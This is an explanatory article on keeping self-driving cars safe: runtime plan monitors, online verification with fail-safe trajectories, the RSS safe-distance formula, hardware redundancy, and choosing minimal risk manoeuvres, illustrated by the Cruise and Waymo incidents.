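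Checking the plan worked better than checking the image in this comparison, but nine unsafe plans are too few for a firm ranking. The consistency check missed two unsafe plans because they matched their explanations, and it cannot find a plan that is wrong in the same way as its explanation. In the full set of 150, a third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they did not match the scene, and the comparison left those cases out.

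A plan monitor also has to look far enough ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the monitor reacted too late when its horizon was short. Extending the horizon from one step to six raised the share of sound plans it rejected from 1% to 11%, but at eight steps the share fell to 2%.

The main objection to plan monitoring is that the monitor needs a correct picture of the scene. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that monitors of a system's decisions often rely on perception without checking it. At a traffic break, a plan to drive through the gap between the patrol cars could pass the monitor's check, and a separate sensor would only confirm that the gap is empty.

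A novelty detector can sometimes help in that situation because it does not need to identify the danger. It might flag police cars weaving across every lane because the stored drives contain nothing similar. It can also raise the alarm before the car has a bad plan, which is a reason to use both kinds of monitor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam et al., 2026) likewise combines a monitor of the vehicle's functions with one for anomalies.

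The alarm for an unfamiliar scene could make the car slow down and leave more room, while the alarm for an unsafe plan could trigger the full fallback. At the traffic break, slowing down would have kept the car behind the patrol cars for longer, even if its software never recognized the officers' maneuver.

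## How does a car keep a safe manoeuvre ready at all times?

An alarm about a strange scene is useful only if the car can still respond safely. If the car starts planning its stop after the alarm, it may already be too close to the obstacle or boxed in by traffic. It can avoid this by planning the stop beforehand, committing to each stretch of driving only after it has found and stored a safe manoeuvre that begins where that stretch ends.

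Suppose a driverless taxi is about to pass a van parked in its lane. It pulls out only as far as a point from which it can still brake or steer back, whatever the oncoming cars do. Before it reaches that point, it looks for another safe manoeuvre that starts further along. If it finds one, it drives on. If not, it carries out the manoeuvre it has stored. A trench behind the van then causes no emergency as long as the sensors detect that something blocks the road, even if nobody designed the car to deal with trenches.

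Nobody can verify every traffic situation in advance, so Pek, Koschi and Althoff propose in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that the car verify its plans while driving. It then only has to verify its next plan in the current scene.

### How the car verifies a plan

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that guarantees "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

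Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, sets out the algorithm in full. The car's ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for every moment. A separate safety layer then takes these steps:

1. It predicts every place that each road user could legally occupy at each moment.
2. It finds the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which a safe way out still exists. Pek calls this the time-to-react.
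3. It computes a fail-safe trajectory that starts at that moment and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
4. If this succeeds in time, it stores the proposed trajectory up to the time-to-react, followed by the fail-safe trajectory, and the car starts driving the first part.
5. If any step fails, the car continues along the last stored trajectory, including its fail-safe ending.

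The prediction relies on reachable sets, which contain every position and speed that a road user could have at a given moment. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres further along after one second, and between 10 and 30 metres after two. The software then removes whatever the law forbids. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, the car can legally travel at most about 26 metres in two seconds.

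The researchers at the Technical University of Munich told the magazine Tech Briefs that exact sets are difficult to compute, so their software uses simplified models of motion that are certain to include everything a real road user can do. The resulting sets are somewhat too large, which may make the car more cautious than necessary.

Reachable sets grow quickly, and after several seconds the other cars could be almost anywhere, so a long trajectory rarely passes the check from beginning to end. The algorithm therefore verifies only the first part of the trajectory and the fallback manoeuvre that follows it.

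The fail-safe trajectory must end with the car either stopped in a safe area, which excludes the middle of a junction, or following another vehicle from far enough back to stop or swerve if that vehicle brakes hard.

Pek proves by induction that the car always has a valid backup. The car starts at a standstill, and its first backup is to stay there. In each later cycle, a new plan either passes the check and provides a new backup, or fails and the car keeps the old one. The old backup is still valid because its prediction already covered every legal movement by other road users. The proof also holds if the planner crashes or finishes too late, because the car can follow the stored backup without a new plan. When a later plan passes, the car returns to normal driving.

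### Tests on a track and on recorded traffic

In August 2018, Pek and Althoff carried out 127 test runs with a BMW 7-series on a closed track near Munich. Their paper, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, reports that the car stayed safe in all of them.

For some runs, the researchers replaced the normal planner with one that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. In one of these runs, the BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s straight towards a foam car. The safety layer allowed this for seven seconds, then took over and stopped the BMW just short of it. In another run, a vehicle cut in about 45 metres ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. When the researchers barred it from using the shoulder in a similar run, it braked in its lane.

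The researchers allowed no other traffic on the track, so they simulated all the moving road users, including the vehicle that cut in. The runs are good evidence that a real car can follow these emergency paths, but they barely test whether it would detect a moving hazard in time.

To study dense traffic, the researchers recorded real scenes around Munich and had the software drive through them in simulation. One planner ignored other road users. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, the safety layer repeatedly overrode this planner, and the car waited less than two seconds before turning safely. In these simulations, though, the other drivers and cyclists repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car.

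Pek also tested the safety layer on a planner that had learned by trial and error to change lanes. With the layer on, the planner had no collisions in ten simulated motorway runs of more than eight minutes each, but it crashed in nine of the ten with the layer off. This comparison exaggerates the layer's benefit, because the planner had trained with the layer on and had never needed to learn to avoid collisions.

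### A safe distance in one formula

A simpler way to keep a safe manoeuvre ready is to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead that the car can always brake in time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate this distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The calculation is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model they developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. RSS turns the legal duty of care into rules that a computer can check, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

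For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance, with shorter symbols than in the original, is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve afterwards.
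- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, pessimistically assuming that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

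As an example, take a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the distance is:

6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 ≈ 23 metres

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, it is:

13.9 + 0.3 + 103.5 − 48.2 ≈ 69 metres

Doubling the speed triples the distance, and other braking values change the result just as much:

| Assumed braking | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
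|---|---|---|
| Rear car 4 m/s², front car 8 m/s² | 23 metres | 69 metres |
| Rear car 6 m/s², front car 8 m/s² | 14 metres | 35 metres |
| Rear car 4 m/s², front car 6 m/s² | 19 metres | 53 metres |
| Rear car 4 m/s², front car stops instantly | 35 metres | 118 metres |

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove, again by induction, that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than B and does not reverse.

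If the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 53 metres at 100 km/h because its software assumes that the front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most, but the front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car is 16 metres short of the room it needs to stop and hits the stationary front car at about 41 km/h.

The rear car cannot measure how hard the car ahead could brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values it assumes. A regulator that chose 6 m/s² as the maximum would let cars follow more closely but accept some crashes when drivers ahead brake harder than that. The regulator would also settle in advance who was responsible for those crashes.

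*Slow Down, Move Over*, a separate 2023 formal verification of RSS, also treats cars that meet head-on in the same lane. It describes the responsibility for avoiding that collision as shared, so the safe distance must be long enough for both cars to stop. At 50 km/h each, with the braking of 4 m/s² used above, they need about 70 metres.

Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other road users to follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method still relies on road users to follow traffic law, but it prepares for a wider range of behaviour within that law than RSS does, and its fallback manoeuvre can be a swerve as well as a stop.

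### A complex planner and a simple checker

The fail-safe method separates the component that proposes a trajectory from the one that approves it. The planner may be a large neural network that nobody fully understands. The checker needs only the proposed trajectory and a model of the surroundings, and engineers can inspect its calculations. Pek argues that only the safety layer would then need certification, so the maker could update the planner at any time.

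In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. A verifier rejects the fail-safe trajectory if it enters any place that other road users could occupy in the worst case. This makes the verifier simpler still, because checking a fail-safe trajectory is easier than finding one.

A correct plan does not help if the car loses its brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware and software faults, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. A car needs both, and for a driverless car functional safety means the car must still be able to stop after a fault, since nobody is there to press the brake pedal.

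Designers usually keep a safe manoeuvre ready by duplicating the parts the car needs to stop safely. A second brake unit can slow the car if the first fails, and a second motor or a second set of windings can keep the steering working. Each backup needs its own power supply, because one blown fuse could otherwise disable it along with the main unit. The car also needs a second computer, though it can be far less powerful than the first. Pek's design keeps the last verified trajectory in duplicated memory, so if the main computer fails, the backup only has to steer and brake along the stored path. It still needs to measure the car's speed and position to do this.

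Duplicating a part helps only to the extent that the two copies fail independently. Suppose each of two brake units fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both units will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects both units, such as a software bug or water in a shared connector box, the car will lose both about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

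The first failure should also trigger a fallback, because the remaining unit has no backup. With the same figures, a car that drives for ten hours on its remaining brake unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it too. If the car stops within a minute, the chance is about 1 in 600,000.

A weaker backup brake also increases the safe following distance. At 100 km/h, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 35 metres to the car ahead. If its main brakes fail and the backup can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 69 metres. The maker can calculate every gap using the backup's braking rate and accept that other cars will keep cutting in, or it can use the main brakes' rate and accept the small risk that the car ahead brakes hard in the seconds after a failure, before the car has dropped back.

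### Where the guarantee stops

The proof is about a model of the world, so it holds for the real car only if the car matches that model. An earlier version of the method, presented in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014), guarantees safety only "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors".

One assumption is that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The safety layer can allow for a half-metre measurement error, but if the perception software misses a cyclist, the prediction will not include the cyclist either. The safety layer, like any plan monitor that relies on the same perception, may then approve a path straight through the cyclist. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want at least two independent sensing systems to detect any object. This helps, although glare or heavy rain may cause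 both to miss it.

The method also assumes that people obey the law. Inverse, an online magazine, gives deliberately driving into traffic as an example of behaviour that the method does not cover, but less extreme violations are much more common. Under the method's legal rules, a pedestrian may not step into the road in front of a passing car. In one of the Munich recordings, a man looking at his phone does this. The simulated car avoided him only because the researchers had removed the rule for him beforehand. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could determine when to remove the rule, and the guarantee would then depend on that module.

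The prediction also needs assumed limits on how people and vehicles move. For the track tests, it capped pedestrians' speed at 2 m/s, which a running child easily exceeds, and other vehicles' acceleration and braking at 5 m/s², although a modern car can brake much harder on a dry road. Makers can choose larger values, but this makes the reachable sets larger.

Pek and Althoff point out that if a collision still happens, the maker can show that someone else broke the traffic rules. That matters in court but doesn't protect the person who was hit. Their method can adjust its predictions when the car detects a road user misbehaving, but this helps only if the misbehaviour starts early enough for the car to respond.

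The method works well for strange objects that the sensors detect, because the checker does not need to identify them. It can treat a sofa, a fallen chimney or a carnival float as a region to avoid, as long as the software can determine where the object is and how fast it could move.

Debris that falls from a lorry is harder to handle. It may stop far more abruptly than any vehicle can brake, much like the case in the last row of the table. A car following 69 metres behind at 100 km/h could then need a gap of up to 118 metres. Small debris may not appear in the model until the car is very close.

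Flooding undermines the assumptions about the car itself. If water on the road halves the car's braking deceleration from 4 to 2 m/s², its braking distance from 50 km/h grows from 24 to 48 metres, so it may need more room than its stored stopping manoeuvre allows. The sensors may also register the water as flat, empty road. Stopping is dangerous if the water is rising, although the proof assumes that a stationary car is safe indefinitely.

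The proof by induction that the car always has a safe manoeuvre assumes that it starts in a safe state, but after a collision it may not be in one. If the sensors can't detect a person trapped underneath, the car's model leaves that person out, and the checker can approve a path to the kerb as clear. Driving even that short distance can cause terrible injuries, as it did in the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco. Better prediction of traffic would not prevent this. The car needs a different rule after an impact, such as staying where it is until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath.

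### Can a car be too cautious to move?

Widening the assumptions to cover more of these cases makes driving harder. A car that must allow for anything anyone might do has no safe plan except to stay parked. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors point out, in discussing RSS, that if the front car might stop instantly, every car has to treat the one ahead as already stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible.

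Shetty (2023) analyses a left turn where something blocks the view of oncoming traffic. In the worst case, a car is approaching just out of sight. That car could stop in time only if it were travelling at less than 17 mph, but a typical speed limit is 30 mph. A self-driving car that must be safe even in the worst case would therefore never make the turn. Shetty raises the alternative of using partial observations to estimate what may be hidden. The car could then make the turn, but with a probability of safety rather than a guarantee.

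How hard the car plans to brake in an emergency also affects how cautiously it drives. A gentle stop is more comfortable but takes longer, so the car has to predict further ahead and the reachable sets grow. From 50 km/h, a stop at 2 m/s² takes about 7 seconds, while one at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Passengers would feel such a stop sharply, but planning for harder braking should mean the car makes fewer emergency stops.

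According to Pek, the car must always have a fallback available, though it may not need to use it. In a recorded lane change in dense traffic, a vehicle behind in the next lane could legally have accelerated and closed the gap. The car could still start to move across because its fail-safe trajectory led back into its original lane. The gap stayed open, and the car completed the change without using the fallback.

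Pek and Althoff also measured how often the safety layer would intervene in ordinary driving. In March 2019, a person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route between Munich and a nearby town, and the researchers later ran the recordings through the safety layer. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. For a trip of average length, 23 minutes, that is about 23 seconds of driving.

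The researchers examined all 101 failures and judged 47 justified. In 26 of those, the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. In 18, the measurements were too uncertain, and in three, a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road. Of the 54 unjustified failures, 33 arose because the software lacked right-of-way rules, 14 came from numerical errors, and seven happened when a vehicle ahead turned into a parking area that was missing from the map. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

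These results weaken the claim that worst-case checks stop a car from making progress, at least on this kind of route. But the driver had right of way on most of the roads, so the car seldom had to find a gap in other traffic. The result could be much worse where the view is blocked, as in Shetty's scenario. A car that slows by 30% for no visible reason may also surprise the driver behind, and a recording cannot show how that driver would react.

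More recent work tries to make the planner less cautious without loosening the safety check. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model ranks possible driving actions, and the software works down the list until it finds one that it can verify. The software uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to help rule out actions that would break traffic rules, and the full reachable sets to determine where a collision is possible. It also computes fail-safe trajectories in parallel. The car can therefore plan around what other drivers will probably do, but an action that fails the worst-case check remains forbidden, however unlikely the collision is.

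## How does a car choose where and how to stop?

A car that always keeps a safe manoeuvre ready often has several to choose from. It may be able to stop where it is, pull onto the shoulder or drive slowly to a car park. The best choice depends on which parts still work, what is around the car and how long it will have to wait for help.

### From a straight stop to a slower trip

The simplest fallback needs little more than brakes, while the most demanding needs almost the whole driving system:

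| Option | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The car leaves its lane on a bend, or traffic hits it from behind |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering and some way to follow the lane | Traffic hits the car from behind |
| Stop on the shoulder | All of the above, and a view of the shoulder and the lanes in between | A collision during the lane change |
| Drive on to a safer place | Enough of the system to drive for several minutes | A second fault on the way |
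| Finish the trip at reduced capability | The whole driving task, at lower speed or on fewer roads | A second fault, with more time for it to occur |

ISO's 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1, classifies three of the ways a car can stop. In type 1, the straight stop, the car only brakes. In type 2, the in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane. In type 3, the road-shoulder stop, it changes lanes to get out of the traffic. The standard sets minimum requirements and test procedures only for types 1 and 2, so it doesn't test how well a car pulls over.

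Stopping in a straight line works much better at low speed. A car braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² needs 96 metres to stop. If it goes straight where the road bends with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 9 metres to the side of its path, more than two lanes away. From 30 km/h, with the same braking on the same bend, it stops in less than 9 metres and drifts about 8 centimetres.

ISO describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. The car may break a traffic rule if that reduces the risk, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically. The standard does not cover the decision to begin it, because many events can lead to a fallback and the industry has not agreed how to classify them.

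According to *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (2026), a study from Keio University in Japan, the car should stop on the shoulder rather than in its lane if possible. It should also generally avoid switching to a more complex manoeuvre once it has started a simpler one. A car heading for the shoulder can stop in its lane instead if a motorcycle comes up on that side. Switching from a lane stop to the shoulder is harder, because a car that has slowed to 20 km/h would have to cut across much faster traffic.

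### Why one stopped state is not enough

A maker restricts a car to an ODD partly so that the safety case, the structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, has to cover only conditions within the ODD. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, point out that this argument holds only if the car has strategies for staying inside the ODD, one of which is reaching a minimal risk condition. Because a system can degrade in many ways, they call for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions.

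No single end state suits every failure. If a maker accepts only "parked off the road", a car with a broken axle cannot reach that state and has no alternative. If the maker accepts "stopped in a lane", a car that has lost only its rear camera can stop in the fast lane of a motorway and still meet the definition.

A car can use a ranked list of stopping places and aim for the best one it can still reach. The list might start with the depot, then a car park, the kerb or shoulder, and the current lane. Each fault rules out some of these places, depending on the surroundings and how long the car can keep driving. A failed side radar may rule out the shoulder in dense traffic but not on an empty road at night, and a car on reserve power may be able to reach the shoulder but not the depot.

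The ranking also makes it easier to apply Bryant Walker Smith's distinction between expected and attainable conditions. The expected condition is the highest-ranked one that the vehicle and its surroundings allow, and the attainable condition is the highest-ranked one that the vehicle's ADS can reach.

### When stopping in the path is right

In June 2019, an industry group published a list of conditions that can justify the lowest entry. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) divides the outcomes into "park vehicle", where the car leaves the driving lane, and "stop-in-path", where it stops in its lane or current path. Parking is the preferred action after a fault that prevents the car from finishing the trip. The consortium accepts a stop in the path in several kinds of case:

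- The car has a severe mechanical failure, such as a broken axle, or its steering or brakes do not carry out a command.
- Several redundant sensors contradict one another, or an event such as an insect swarm blinds many of them at once.
- Slow, heavy traffic keeps the car from the roadside until its reserve power is nearly gone.
- A crash has damaged the car too badly for it to leave the lane.
- Sudden snow or extreme rain takes the car outside its ODD.
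- The road is flooded, or something blocks both the road and the shoulder.

In some of these cases, such as a broken axle, the car can do little except stop. In others, it could still drive, but moving would be worse than staying put or pointless. For example, when a car faces a fallen tree on a narrow one-way road, the consortium advises it to wait until someone clears the tree or the fleet operator steps in.

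The entry for flooded roads makes sense only when the water is still ahead of the car. Once the water is rising around the wheels, the car should back out if it can.

The consortium asks standards writers to settle when a car should give up trying to park. This matters, for example, when the car is running on reserve power. If the reserve lasts 60 seconds and a gentle stop takes 5, the car can look for a gap in the traffic for at most 55 seconds. Then it must brake, even if a gap seems about to open, or it may lose power while still moving. The consortium also wants a stopped car to stay stationary without power, which a mechanical parking brake can ensure.

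The consortium says its list of environmental conditions is not exhaustive, and nobody could complete it, for the same reasons that nobody can list every driving situation. When a condition is not on the list, the car needs a way to compare its options directly.

### Comparing the lane with the shoulder

A car that stops in its lane risks being hit there for as long as it waits. A car that moves to the shoulder takes a risk during the move and then a smaller one while it waits. With T as the waiting time in minutes, the approximate chances of a collision are:

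lane: pT

shoulder: m + sT

Here p is the chance per minute of being struck in the lane, s is the same chance on the shoulder, and m is the risk of the move itself. The two options are equally risky when:

T = m / (p − s)

For any longer wait, the shoulder is safer.

The figures in this comparison are assumptions for illustration. On a motorway, other traffic hits a stopped car once every 2,000 minutes in a lane and once every 50,000 minutes on the shoulder. On a city street, it does so once every 50,000 minutes in the lane and once every million minutes at the kerb. Pulling over is very safe when every sensor works, but much riskier when the car cannot see the side it is moving towards, especially on a motorway.

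| Situation | Risk of the move | 10 minutes in the lane | Move, then 10 minutes at the side | Moving is safer for waits above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, all sensors working | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.021% | 1 second |
| Motorway, blind on the shoulder side | 1% | 0.5% | 1.02% | 21 minutes |
| City street, all sensors working | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.002% | 32 seconds |
| City street, blind on the kerb side | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.101% | 53 minutes |

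A car with working sensors should leave the lane in almost every case. For the car with impaired sensors on the motorway, the better choice depends on how long it must wait for a recovery crew. It should stay in its lane if the crew arrives within 10 minutes, but try for the shoulder if the crew needs half an hour.

The car cannot know how long it will wait, so it must use an average, which may be far from the typical wait. Suppose nine waits in ten last 5 minutes and the tenth lasts three hours. The average is 22.5 minutes, which narrowly favours the shoulder, even though a crew would usually arrive long before the 21-minute mark. An event that stops hundreds of cars at once lengthens every car's wait and strengthens the case for moving.

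The severity of the crash can also reverse the result. A lorry hitting a stationary car at full speed will usually do more harm than a sideswipe during a lane change. If we count a collision with the stopped car as five times as harmful as one during a lane change, the 21 minutes shrink to about 4.

Driving on can be safer than stopping on the shoulder if help will take a long time to arrive. Suppose a car with a minor fault is 2 km from a motorway exit with a car park, which it can reach in 2.4 minutes at 50 km/h. If the chance of a crash is 0.03% per minute, because the car is slow and may develop a second fault, the drive carries a risk of 0.072%. That is more than three times the risk of waiting 10 minutes on the shoulder, but driving to the exit is safer if help would take longer than about 36 minutes.

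The formula treats every minute as equally dangerous, but the first few seconds may be more dangerous because drivers behind do not expect a car to stop in the lane. The formula also counts only crashes that involve the car itself, but a stopped car can cause harm in other ways, such as by blocking an ambulance.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A pull-over is normally better than a stop in the lane. In San Francisco in 2023, it was the worse choice by far.

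On the evening of 2 October, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but struck her at about 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over, reaching about 12 km/h and dragging her roughly 6 metres before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

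The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software had been tracking the woman before the collision, but its estimate of her position was no longer accurate. A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

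The car's manoeuvre depended on how the software classified the collision. After a side impact, such as a scrape from a passing vehicle, the other party is normally beside the car, so clearing the lane makes sense. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car must not move, because the person may be underneath it. The software misidentified the location of the impact and therefore assumed that nobody was under the car or in its path. Pulling over was the standard response under that assumption.

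Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. For such a driver, not knowing where the woman was would itself have been a reason to stay put.

Under the assumed city figures, a car that stays in the lane for ten minutes has a 0.02% chance of being struck, compared with 0.002% for ten minutes at the kerb, including the move. Suppose that moving with a person underneath always causes harm as serious as that collision. Pulling over is then justified only if the chance that someone is underneath is less than the difference between the two risks, 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,500. If the software estimates a 99% chance that nobody is there, the remaining 1% is still more than 50 times that limit.

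The same calculation gives a limit of about 1 in 210 on a motorway, where waiting in the lane is far more dangerous. A rule that a car must stay put after every impact would therefore protect people well in city streets but could leave cars standing in fast traffic after a minor bump. Even on a motorway, the software would need strong evidence before moving the car that the space under it was empty.

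Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a crash of this kind. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is rare enough for a large test programme to miss. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and officials there said the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

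### When the stop itself creates the danger

A car that stops in the wrong place at a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped between a crossing's gate arm and the tracks while a train went past. A bystander's video shows the arm resting on the car's roof (The Independent, *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm*).

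BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation for why its car stopped past the arm at a railroad crossing. The lights had just begun to flash, and the car calculated that braking hard enough to stop before the arm might cause a vehicle behind to hit it, so it braked more gently. Waymo says the car was more than 2.5 metres from the tracks and in no danger from the train. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* contrasts this distance with advice from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to stop at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the nearest rail.

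The car's third option was to carry on across the tracks. Nobody has published its speed or position, but suppose, as an illustration, that it was travelling at 50 km/h and was 20 metres from the arm when the lights came on. Ignoring response time, it would stop in 16 metres if it braked hard at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3 m/s², it would need 32 metres and stop 12 metres past the arm. To clear the tracks, it might have to travel 40 metres, which would take about 3 seconds. American federal rules require crossing signals to give at least 20 seconds' warning of a train, so the car would have time to cross if the road beyond was clear.

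Waymo told The Independent that the car had been "acting conservatively". The gentler stop reduced the risk of being hit from behind, but it left the car where a push from another vehicle could have sent it onto the tracks. Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it ran more tests. According to BGR, the company also cited more than 300 trips over similar crossings without a problem. By the formula for failure-free driving, 300 trips without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, and the Austin stop means the record was not failure-free.

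In San Diego, a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that the car backed through the crossing gates at the County Center/Little Italy station on Monday 16 November. According to the Bosnian news site Mondo, a station guard told the local broadcaster CBS8 that two passengers had got out when they saw the gates coming down. The empty car then reversed, breaking the gate and smashing its rear window. Nobody was hurt, and a Waymo employee later drove the car away.

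The video shows the car standing between the lowered gates of a level crossing on a wet evening, with the red lights flashing. *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello*, from the Italian motoring site SicurAUTO, describes the car hesitating for a few moments and then reversing, after which a train passes in the background. The bystanders in the recording think the car made the right decision in the end.

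Reversing through the gate was the right last move, because a broken gate does far less harm than a collision with a train, and gate arms are built to give way. But the car should not have been on the crossing. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* attributes this to an apparent wrong turn, while SicurAUTO blames the software for entering the crossing without confirming that the car could clear it in time. The city's transit operator is investigating, and Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions. It is unknown whether the ADS chose to reverse by itself or a person at Waymo intervened.

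In a similar incident earlier, on 7 January in Phoenix, a passenger fled a Waymo that had stopped on light-rail tracks as trains approached from both directions. The car then reversed along the tracks. In IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026), Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University calls it an edge case and suggests that construction around the road had confused the car. The tracks were relatively new, but a railway crossing is permanent and a maker can map it, so unusual conditions on the approach do not excuse a design that lets the car wait there.

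Some of these stops may not have been fallbacks. ISO does not count a temporary stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the car is within its ODD and can still drive, and the Austin car was probably just braking for a signal. A train can hit a stopped car whatever the reason for the stop, so the software needs to identify unacceptable stopping places for every kind of stop.

The formula assumes a constant risk per minute, which is wrong for a car stopped on the tracks. A collision is very unlikely until a train comes, and then almost certain. If trains pass every five minutes, the next one is on average two and a half minutes away, which is too soon to rely on a recovery crew arriving first.

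A maker can program the car never to plan a stop that ends on the crossing, just as Pek's planner does not count the middle of a junction as a safe place to finish. Before entering, the car must find enough free space on the far side. If it gets stuck on the crossing anyway, a separate rule should make it leave by any path without people on it, even through a gate.

A stopped car should move if it is on railway tracks, but it should stay where it is if it has just hit a pedestrian. A rule of staying stopped when in doubt would have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco, but it could have led to a collision in San Diego.

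### Choosing by estimated risk

Researchers have begun to replace fixed orders of preference with estimates of the current danger. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* does this for motorway cars that have lost one or more sensors. Its simulated car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras.

The study first works out how each failure affects the information a fallback needs about lane markings, the shoulder and surrounding traffic. It then sorts the resulting hazards by the kind of control they affect. Some affect only lane changes, some also affect lane keeping, and some affect braking and speed. For example, if the front camera fails, the car can no longer detect lane markings, so both changing lanes and staying in the lane become hazardous. A failed side radar may make only lane changes hazardous.

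The software then places imaginary vehicles where the car can no longer see and uses two measures to help choose a manoeuvre. Time-to-collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Time headway is the gap divided by the speed of the vehicle behind.

Suppose the car is doing 80 km/h and can no longer detect vehicles more than 40 metres behind it in the next lane. The software assumes that a vehicle is just beyond that range, travelling at 110 km/h. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is about 4.8 seconds. If the lane change takes 5 seconds, the assumed vehicle would have to brake, so the car should slow down in its own lane or wait for a better moment.

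In simulations of three motorway scenarios with combined sensor failures, the strategy reduced the risk of collision and used the sensors that still worked. But in the study, a failure means a complete loss of data, and a sensor that keeps sending wrong data may be harder to handle. The Cruise car's camera had not failed in this sense, since it recorded the woman's legs.

Assuming that a hidden space contains a vehicle makes the shoulder look more dangerous than it usually is, because the space is often empty. That caution is appropriate if the car can stop safely in its lane. If the car would have to wait there for an hour in fast traffic, the software may avoid the small, brief risk of moving to the shoulder and accept the larger, longer risk of staying in the lane. Time-to-collision and headway measure danger only over the next few seconds, so a car that relies on them also needs to estimate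 the danger of waiting.

Other vehicles could make the move safer. The Keio study describes earlier work by Vu and colleagues in which nearby automated vehicles coordinate with the damaged one, but criticizes the approach for relying heavily on communication between vehicles and on precise positioning. Another limitation is that most of the traffic around a damaged car will have human drivers for years to come.

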